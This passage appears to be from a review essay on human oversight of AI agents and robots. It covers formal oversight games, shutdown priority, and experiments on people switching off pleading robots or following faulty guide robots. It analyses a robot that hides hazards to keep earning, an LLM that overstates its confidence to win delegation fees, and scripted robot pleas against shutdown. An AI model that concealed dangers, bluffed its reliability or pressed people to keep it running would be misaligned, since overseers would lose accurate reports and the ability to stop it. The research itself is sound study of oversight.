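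Their solution is to let her say she can't compare the options. The robot then learns a separate score for each thing she cares about, and no alternative is clearly better than deferring to a rational human. This guarantee is weaker than before, because deferring may not be clearly better than the alternatives either. The finding applies to chatbots too, since developers often train them on choices between two answers without letting people say that the answers are incomparable.

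Benavoli and colleagues also propose that a shutdown instruction should take absolute priority over the robot's task. A fixed bonus for obeying would not be enough. If obeying were worth 100 and each completed task 10, a robot with more than ten tasks left would score higher by ignoring the instruction. They therefore rank outcomes first by whether the robot obeyed, and use task success only to break ties. They leave how to build such a system to future work. The rule would not stop the file-deleting assistant from running legacy code, because when the assistant acts, the user has not told it to shut down.

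In reply to Garber and colleagues, they accept that their guarantees fail if the human and the robot hold different beliefs about the world. They argue that the human and robot then effectively have different utilities, and that researchers should study them as separate agents who form a coalition. This approach may be necessary for lasting disagreements, but communication is a simpler remedy in the file-deletion game. Its players start with the same probabilities and want the same outcome, so they would agree as soon as one told the other what it had seen.

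## A warehouse robot that knows more than its supervisor, over repeated rounds

In the file-deletion game, the user could infer something from a request for approval because she knew when the assistant would ask. Yunjin Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* considers a supervisor who infers nothing from the request, and examines whether she would learn to make such inferences over many rounds.

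In its main example, a warehouse operator with no background in robotics supervises a wheeled robot arm. The robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf with a fast, long-reaching grasp. Its cameras and force sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the grasp will probably bring the stack down. The operator can't see this from the floor, and the robot doesn't know how much she values safety compared with speed.

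The robot can proceed or ask, and the operator can trust it or oversee it. She chooses before she knows whether it has asked. She can halt the grasp for that round only if she is overseeing and the robot asks. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, designed this interface for settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, so safety depends on whether the agent asks.

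### Why the robot does not ask

The operator judges each retrieval by what she can observe afterwards:

| What she observes | Damaged shelf | Sound shelf | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | 70% | 0% | −1,000 |
| Robot drops the item | 20% | 0% | −700 |
| Normal pick, shelf unstable later | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Pick 30% faster, no incident | 0% | 80% | +500 |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | 0% | 15% | +200 |

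The grasp is therefore worth −840 on average if the shelf is damaged and +430 if it is sound. The robot shares this payoff. Asking carries a penalty of 100 for the pair because it interrupts the work, and overseeing carries none.

The operator initially gives a probability of 0.30 to the shelf being damaged, so she expects the grasp to be worth

$$0.70 \times 430 - 0.30 \times 840 = +49.$$

She trusts the robot because the figure is positive. She would oversee only if she put the probability of damage above $430/(430+840)$, or about 0.34. Tong calls her rule myopic because she keeps her initial estimate even when the robot asks.

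The robot knows that the shelf is damaged and wants to avoid the accident as much as its supervisor would. But it expects her to let the grasp go ahead whether or not it asks, so asking would only raise the loss from 840 to 940. It proceeds without asking, and the stack falls 70% of the time.

Now suppose both of them understand that the robot asks only if the shelf is damaged. An ask then makes the operator certain of the damage, she halts the grasp, and the pair loses 100 instead of 840. The robot can't be sure that she would halt it, since some operators would want the item even from a damaged shelf. It gives a probability of 0.5 to her being the kind who would object. Compared with always proceeding, asking about damaged shelves gains the pair an average of

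$$0.30 \times (0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 96.$$

For an operator who does object, the average value of a retrieval rises from 49 to 271.

If the robot asked about every grasp, the supervisor would learn nothing from being asked, so she would approve each time and the average would fall to −51.

### The region of avoidable harm

Let $b$ be the robot's probability that the operator would object to the grasp on a damaged shelf, and $q$ her probability that the shelf is damaged. If she understands what an ask means, a robot at a damaged shelf should ask whenever $840b$ is more than 100, or $b$ is above about 0.12. Her initial estimate $q$ doesn't affect this decision, because an ask makes her certain that the shelf is damaged. It affects only how often the robot faces the decision.

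If she ignores the meaning of an ask, the robot gains by asking only if $q$ is also above 0.34. The cases in between, where

$$b > 0.12 \quad\text{and}\quad q \le 0.34,$$

make up what Tong calls a "slab" of avoidable harm. In these cases the robot knows about the danger and halting would help on average, but it expects no response and so doesn't ask.

In this model, the operator can do better in a more dangerous warehouse, even though the robot knows no more than before. When $q$ is 0.30, her average payoff is only 49 because she doesn't believe the robot's ask. If damaged shelves become more common and $q$ rises to 0.35, she is worried enough to halt the grasp when the robot asks, so a robot at a damaged shelf does ask, and her average payoff rises to about 245.

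The supervisor could have worked out what the robot's ask meant. A robot that shares her payoff would never give up 100 to ask about a sound shelf, so she should treat any ask as a warning. A standing rule to halt whenever the robot asks would work just as well, without this reasoning. Tong suggests that a supervisor might still ignore an ask because the two sides have no agreed protocol, the ask isn't credible, or the interface doesn't present it as a warning.

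An employer could deal with the first of these by telling the supervisor, on her first day, under what conditions the robot asks. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found that a prior agreement helps in their repeated game, where the human signals to the assistant. Without one, the pair's total loss against its guaranteed benchmark over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If the two agree beforehand how the assistant will decode the human's actions, the loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the loss over 10,000 rounds is 1,000 without an agreement and 100 with one.

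Credibility is harder to keep if the system asks all the time. In Tong's software version of the example, a chief executive who can't read code supervises a coding agent. The agent wants to rewrite the login module and has found a hidden bug that the rewrite would expose. A warning about the bug would be easy to miss among hundreds of routine requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure doesn't show that people approve harmful ones. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention.

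In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested more selective requests on a real robot. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while they also checked its labels on photographs. One version asked for help whenever the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10. Another had learned from simulated missions to ask when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help.

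The second version asked for help 10.7 times in ten minutes instead of 17.0, and 63% of its requests led to useful help, compared with 47%. The robot explored 678 square metres instead of 596, and people reported a lower workload. But they did not trust the robot significantly more or rate its requests as more useful. Participants mostly judged when to step in by what they could see, such as the robot slowing down or stopping. The experiment therefore supports asking less often and at better times, but it doesn't show that people would believe a robot about a danger they couldn't see.

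### Learning from accidents

The avoidable harm in the one-round game depends on the operator's estimate staying at 0.30. In the repeated game, the shelf's condition stays the same, the robot proposes the same grasp each round, and the operator sees what happens whenever the robot goes ahead. Tong calls this passive learning because the robot does nothing to inform her.

In the warehouse, the supervisor always learns enough in one round to halt the next grasp. A toppled stack or a dropped item is impossible with a sound shelf, so either one makes her certain of the damage, and the chance of seeing one is 90% in each round. The remaining outcome, a normal pick, is twice as likely from a damaged shelf as from a sound one, so it raises her probability of damage from 0.30 to 0.46, above the 0.34 she needs. However, the average loss in that first round is 840.

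Most hazards are less obvious. For these, Tong derives limits on how long she takes to learn. On the log-odds scale, each outcome shifts her belief by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, damaged shelf to sound. If the shelf really is damaged, this shift averages some positive amount $\eta$. Her belief wanders up and down but drifts towards the truth. Let $L$ be the distance on this scale from her initial belief $q_0$ to the threshold $q^*$,

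$$L = \log\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} - \log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0},$$

and let $M_+$ be the largest upward step that a single outcome can cause. The average number of rounds $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ before she crosses the threshold then satisfies

$$\frac{L}{\eta} \ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\tau] \ \le\ \frac{L+M_+}{\eta}.$$

To pass the threshold, her belief must climb at least $L$, and it can overshoot by at most one step. Dividing the total climb by the average climb per round gives the number of rounds. The result requires that every outcome possible with one kind of shelf is also possible with the other, so it doesn't apply to the warehouse numbers, where a single accident shows which kind of shelf it is.

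This can be slow. In an invented variant, a serious accident happens in 20% of retrievals from a damaged shelf and 10% of those from a sound one, and the average payoffs are still −840 and +430. Then $\eta$ is about 0.044. If the operator starts from 0.30, she needs between 4 and 20 rounds on average before she is willing to halt anything. If she starts from 0.05, because damaged shelves are rare, she needs between 51 and 67, and the pair loses at least 43,000 on average in that time.

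### Learning from asks

The robot can also teach the operator by asking. Suppose it asks only when the shelf is damaged, and then in every round. Tong assumes that the operator responds one round late. In the first round she has already decided to trust the robot, so the grasp goes ahead despite the question, and the pair loses 840 for the accident and 100 for asking. Since the robot would not have asked if the shelf were sound, her probability of damage then goes to 1, and from the second round on she halts the grasp whenever the robot asks. If she could respond in the same round, she would halt the first grasp too.

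Each later round still costs 100. The robot goes on proposing the grasp, since the model fixes what it proposes, and it has to ask each time to let her stop it. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the gain from this policy over proceeding forever without oversight is

$$\frac{840\,b\,\gamma - 100}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the gain is 2,780. An operator who objects to the grasp gains 6,560, while one who doesn't object loses 1,000 because the robot keeps asking her about something she always approves. Tong acknowledges that this is wasteful and keeps it only to make the policy simple to analyse. A better robot would stop asking once she had approved the grasp while knowing about the damage.

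Asking is worthwhile only if $b$ is above $0.12/\gamma$, or about 0.13 here. The threshold is higher than in the one-round game because the penalty for the first ask is immediate, while the benefit starts a round later.

Proceeding forever is a weak baseline, though, because a real operator would also learn from the accidents. In the warehouse, she learns enough from the first grasp whether or not the robot asks. With the one-round delay, the first ask adds 100 to the loss and does not bring the halt any sooner. In the variant where she starts from 0.05, asking is far better. Without discounting, an operator who objects would have lost about 6,000 by round 51, compared with at least 43,000 on average if she had to learn from accidents alone. Tong does not settle the best mix of asking and learning from accidents.

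The loss of 100 recurs partly because the model has no way to ban the grasp with a single instruction or to repair the bracket. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a repair finished before the second round would be worth 4,770 to the operator, since every retrieval from then on would earn 430 instead of losing 100.

### When the damage carries over

In Tong's game, the warehouse physically resets after each round. A stack that topples today is back on the same bad bracket tomorrow, and the aisle is clear. Learning from accidents therefore looks less harmful than it would be in a warehouse where the first collapse injured someone or weakened the next rack.

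Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model the opposite case, in which each incident makes others more likely for a while. In their model, a supervisor decides how carefully to check an AI agent's work and when to take over or hand back control. They also looked at records of coding agents. In one session, an agent tried to read a file at the wrong location and later reported that some setup code was missing, although it had already seen that code. Across 78 sessions with 52 such errors, a model that accounted for earlier errors predicted later ones better than one that didn't.

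Yan and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and their labels as provisional. Tong's game would produce the same pattern, since accidents there come in runs because the shelf stays damaged, not because one accident causes the next. Under either explanation, a supervisor has reason to look more closely after an error, but an early halt also prevents later errors only if one error causes another. If so, the case for responding immediately to an ask would be stronger, since a delay of even one round could start a chain of failures.

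A halt in Tong's game also lasts for one round. The operator gives up a single retrieval, so she can halt on fairly weak evidence. In Overman and Bayati's original game, she can shut the agent down permanently, and the physical state also carries over. A permanent shutdown would end the repeated asking, but it would also end all the robot's useful work, and if she shut it down by mistake, she would never see the good outcomes that could show she was wrong. She would therefore want better evidence before shutting it down. A robot that shared her payoff would have to consider whether its warning might lead her to shut it down when she only needed to stop one grasp.

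### A robot that gains by not asking

An ask is credible in this game because the robot shares the operator's payoff. Tong doesn't analyse a robot with other goals, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from the model. Suppose the robot instead gets 50 for every retrieval it attempts, regardless of what falls off the shelf. If it asks about a damaged shelf, the operator halts the grasp and the robot gets nothing. It therefore never asks, and behaves the same at damaged and sound shelves.

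Teaching the operator to believe the robot when it asks was the remedy before, but now it misleads her. If she thinks the robot always asks about damaged shelves, she concludes from its silence that the shelf is sound, when her probability of damage should have stayed at 0.30. She might then walk under the shelf or cancel an inspection. She still learns the truth from accidents, but under these rules she can't act on it, because she can halt the robot only when it asks. She needs a stop button that works without the robot's cooperation, or someone to look at the bracket.

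She could also threaten to retire a robot that she catches hiding a hazard. In the warehouse example, she discovers a damaged shelf 90% of the time, so the threat works if the robot values its future work at more than about 56. In the variant where sound shelves also have accidents, a single accident doesn't prove that the robot hid anything, so she would sometimes retire an honest robot.

Differing goals do not always cause this problem. Overman and Bayati prove that extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human if two conditions hold. A single function must track what each player gains by changing its own behaviour, and asking must be a burden to the agent in a sense they define. A robot rewarded per retrieval cannot meet both conditions, because it gains by asking less while the operator loses. Their proof also assumes that neither side has private information.

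*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a repeated game between a user and an AI agent that earns a fee whenever she delegates a task to it. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and she sees how well it performs only if she delegates. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its record by reporting low confidence to discourage her from delegating, so she can't rely on learning from outcomes as the warehouse operator does.

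Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium in the two-round version. If the user believed that all reports were honest, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. Bluffing would then not damage the agent's reputation, so the agent would bluff to earn the fee. An agent whose reputation is secure enough to survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about the future.

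They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Knowing exactly how the model reports would recover less than a third of that loss, because the rest is due to information missing from the reports. The experiment used formulas in place of human users, and the prompts set up the conflict of interest explicitly, so the 56% is not an estimate of how often deployed systems overstate their confidence.

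A designer could try to restore honesty by scoring each report against what happens afterwards. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) examines this remedy for an agent whose reports also determine whether it gets approval to act, and works out when that second use makes truthful reporting break down. The robot paid per retrieval has this conflict, since it would lose the job if it reported honestly about the bracket. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) adds that the designer must reward obedience as well as honesty, because the agent still acts after it reports. A robot might claim that it can't manage the fast grasp, receive permission for a slow one, and then use the fast one anyway.

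## Experiments on people asked to switch off or stop following a robot

In the formal models, a person who can switch off a robot treats its behaviour as evidence and stops it if she expects to do better without it. In experiments with real people, some participants kept a robot running because they felt sorry for it, and others followed a robot that had just lost its way.

### A game partner that begs to stay on

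In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a small robot with a movable face. The robot suggested good moves to some players and poor moves to others. It was also either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

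Players read in the instructions that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the order over a walkie-talkie, every version of the robot begged to stay on. The switch was a dial, and the robot's speech slowed as the player turned it.

All 38 people in the final analysis switched the robot off. The table shows how many seconds they took on average, from the order until the dial reached "off":

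| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Good suggestions | 15.3 | 34.5 |

People took significantly longer to switch off the robot when it gave good suggestions (p = 0.048) and when it was agreeable (p = 0.015). But each group had only 8 or 11 people, and their times varied widely, so Bartneck and colleagues advise great care in interpreting the results.

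The robot's suggestions were evidence of its competence, at least at Mastermind, so a Bayesian observer who believed the instructions might reasonably hesitate longer before erasing a good player than a poor one. Players rightly did not treat politeness as evidence of competence. When the suggestions were good, they rated the agreeable robot's intelligence at 5.0 out of 7 and the disagreeable robot's at 4.8, yet they took 19 seconds longer to switch off the agreeable one.

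Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the agreeable robot seemed more alive. However, they used hesitation to measure how alive it seemed, and people may have hesitated out of embarrassment or curiosity about what the robot would say next. Because every robot begged, the experiment also doesn't show what difference the begging made.

### A robot that objects

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested the effect of a robot's plea not to be switched off. Eighty-five people each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. In the social version, Nao joked and talked about itself, and in the functional version it kept to the task. The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.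 Nao begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Whether the conversation had been social or functional made no significant difference to this choice. Eight of the 14 who left it on said that they felt sorry for the robot, and six that they didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wanted to see if the interaction would continue, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. (Some gave several reasons.)

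Those who did switch it off took the following number of seconds on average before they first tried:

| | Robot silent | Robot objects |
|---|---|---|
| Functional conversation | 4.3 | 14.4 |
| Social conversation | 5.1 | 6.2 |

People hesitated longest when the robot objected after a functional conversation. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the longest hesitation when a sociable robot objected, as had happened with the agreeable iCat. The researchers suggest that people took longer to make sense of a sudden show of emotion from a businesslike robot. The times exclude people who left the robot on, so a group could look quick because its most reluctant members are missing. People who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards, but they did not hesitate longer.

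Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, ran a close follow-up with 106 students. This time the experimenter had told everyone beforehand to switch Nao off at the end. When they were about to do so, the robot asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. A third (35) did not switch it off at first. This is close to Horstmann and colleagues' 30%, but it includes people who only said they didn't know what to do. The experimenter then assured those who were unsure that switching the robot off would not harm it, and everyone eventually switched it off.

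Őrsi and colleagues had also predicted that people would give in more often to a robot they had worked with as an equal than to one they had supervised. In the study, 34% of equals and 28% of supervisors gave in, which was not a significant difference. Supervisors refused the request faster, and those who gave in took longer to do so. Every robot objected, so the study can't show how many people would have hesitated without an objection.

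### Sympathy, obedience and evidence

Nao's objection seemed to reveal a goal of staying on, but it gave people no information about whether leaving it on would be good for them. Almost any goal gives a robot a reason to avoid being switched off, so a plea does little to help a supervisor tell a good robot from a bad one. An objection would be useful evidence if the robot made it only when, for example, it had not finished saving the supervisor's work. It would then work like the warehouse robot's question about the damaged shelf.

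The people who left Nao on may still have been reasoning sensibly. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 1% probability to the robot's being able to suffer, and thinks a robot that can suffer is three times as likely to beg as one that can't. After hearing the plea, she should raise that probability to about 3%. Because leaving the robot on had no downside for participants, even a 3% chance of cruelty could be reason enough to do so. If the robot were about to damage something, the same 3% would be a much weaker reason to leave it on. None of these experiments varied the stakes, so they don't show whether people would make that adjustment.

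Prior beliefs about machines also affect people's decisions, as they should in Bayesian reasoning. Őrsi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Spatola in which people who believed that mind and body are separate were more likely to switch off a protesting robot. In Horstmann and colleagues' study, the robot's objection did not significantly change how long people with very negative attitudes to robots took to switch it off. Bartneck, quoted in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, argued that the robots of the day had no intelligence that would justify keeping them on.

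Obedience to the experimenter can work against sympathy. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment, modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which an experimenter urged people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. Everyone went up to the maximum, despite showing compassion for the robot. Obedience may also explain the effect of the reassurance in Őrsi and colleagues' study, where the person in charge told people that the robot would come to no harm. They may have responded to that person's authority or to the information itself.

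The way a robot moves after people switch it off can change their impression of it. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robot arm that had appeared to watch them sort screws. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as is usual, and most of this group described the robot as dying. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself first, and most said that it had gone to sleep. This second group also rated the robot as more likeable and intelligent than the first group did, although both had seen the same behaviour until the shutdown. A gentler shutdown might make people more willing to switch a robot off next time, but the study did not test this.

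*Too good to be true*, a 2024 study in which a robot called out to passers-by, found that people sometimes reject free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. A robot's plea for mercy may arouse less suspicion than a free gift, but none of the experiments in this section compared the two.

### Following a robot that has just lost its way

Sympathy cannot easily explain why people follow a robot that navigates badly. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), a guide robot led participants to a meeting room, performing poorly for half of them. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, it led people in circles or into the wrong room, or stopped, in which case a researcher said it had broken down. The researchers then closed the door and filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an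 alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the nearby doorway marked with exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main analysis followed the robot, including those who had seen it fail minutes earlier. That figure appears to leave out some people who did not follow it. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part, the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and another two stayed in the room.

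The earlier tour was evidence of how well the robot could find its way around that building, so a Bayesian observer should have trusted it less afterwards. She might still have followed it, though. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she is at first 90% sure the robot is reliable, and that an unreliable robot is ten times as likely as a reliable one to get lost on the tour. After watching it get lost, she should be 47% sure. Following the robot is still the better choice if she thinks there is a 40% chance that the fire has spared the marked exit, but not if she thinks the chance is 60%.

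Since everyone followed, we can't tell from the experiment whether people ignored the robot's mistakes or thought less of it but still preferred its route. The group that saw the mistakes was also small. Even if one person in five would normally refuse after such a tour, all 13 people in a group would still follow about 5% of the time.

Participants may also have assumed that the robot knew something they didn't, such as where the fire was. It carried an "Emergency Guide Robot" sign, which lit up after the alarm. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, mention this kind of assumption as one reason people trust robots too much. The robot's earlier detours would matter less if it were linked to the building's fire sensors, but nothing in its behaviour showed that it was, so people who assumed this were relying on the sign and the situation. Georgia Tech Research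 Institute, where the researchers worked, offers the related explanation that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure.

Follow-up tests give stronger evidence of too much trust. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave the way they had come in. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) reports that furniture blocked the room and that some people followed the robot's directions anyway. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. The mistakes they had seen minutes earlier, on the way to the meeting room, apparently affected their trust less. But the whole project had only 42 participants, so these follow-up groups were very small.

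### When people do stop following

Some of the same researchers found a different pattern in computer simulations, reported in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017). Online participants had to find their way out of two virtual mazes, and before each one they chose whether to use a robot guide. The robot went straight to the exit, took a long detour, or stopped in a corner without reaching it. In one experiment, participants could earn a one-dollar bonus for getting out quickly. In the other, they had to imagine a real emergency and "survived" only if they got out in time.

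The table shows how many of those who had used the robot in the first maze chose it again:

| What the robot did in the first maze | Bonus version | Emergency version |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the exit | 83% | 97% |
| Took a detour or stopped | 70% | 50% |

In the emergency version, people responded to a robot's failure roughly as a Bayesian observer would. The robot's performance was direct evidence of how good it was at the task they were about to repeat. They had also read that about half of people survived without a robot, so they knew their chances without one. Those who kept using a failed robot often said they were curious, that it was better than no help, or that it might do better next time. The kind of failure made no significant difference, although a robot that eventually finds the exit is arguably more useful than one that never does.

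In the bonus version, reported trust in the failed robots fell by 53 percentage points, but the difference in use between failed and successful robots was not statistically significant. Of the 42 people who chose a failed robot again, 20 did not say that they trusted it, and 12 of those 20 chose it out of curiosity. A designer who measured only how often people used the robot would have overestimated their trust in it.

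People also have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another robot kept driving into a wall near the exit, and people didn't realise anything was wrong. The researchers dropped both kinds of failure from the main experiments, which therefore tested how people respond to failures that are fairly easy to see.

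Several differences could explain why half of the people abandoned a failed robot in the simulated maze emergency and nobody did in the smoke-filled building. In the maze, participants answered questions about their trust before choosing again, and the second task was nearly the same as the first. In the building, participants had to decide at once, with a physical robot in front of them, and could have seen the evacuation as a new task. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

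More communication from a robot does not necessarily lead people to make better decisions. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot away from the crowd if it explained its directions. Explanations help only if they make people more willing to follow good directions than bad ones. In a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner still said that people tend to rely on robots when they should not.

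### What participants had at stake

Participants made all of these decisions in laboratories, university buildings or computer simulations, and most of those in the switch-off studies were students who had spent ten minutes or less with the robot. Hidden operators controlled iCat, Nao and the guide robot. The pleas were therefore scripted, and the robots made them whether or not there was any reason to leave them on.

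More importantly for assistance games, no participant had a real stake in the robot's goal. Nobody needed Nao to finish a job or would have suffered if it had stayed on with the wrong goal. The evacuation experiment came closest, because people who believed the fire was real wanted the robot to get them out, but they could only follow it or ignore it. People working with the table-clearing robot could at least lose points by intervening or by failing to intervene.

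A better test would give people a task whose result mattered to them and a robot whose objections were sometimes justified. For instance, switching the robot off could destroy unfinished work in half the trials and prevent a serious mistake in the other half. The robot could object with a reason that people could check, or with a plea that sounded equally urgent in both cases. The checkable reason would help people decide correctly more often if they relied on evidence. If they acted out of sympathy, the plea would make them leave the robot on as often when it was about to do harm as when it had work to finish.
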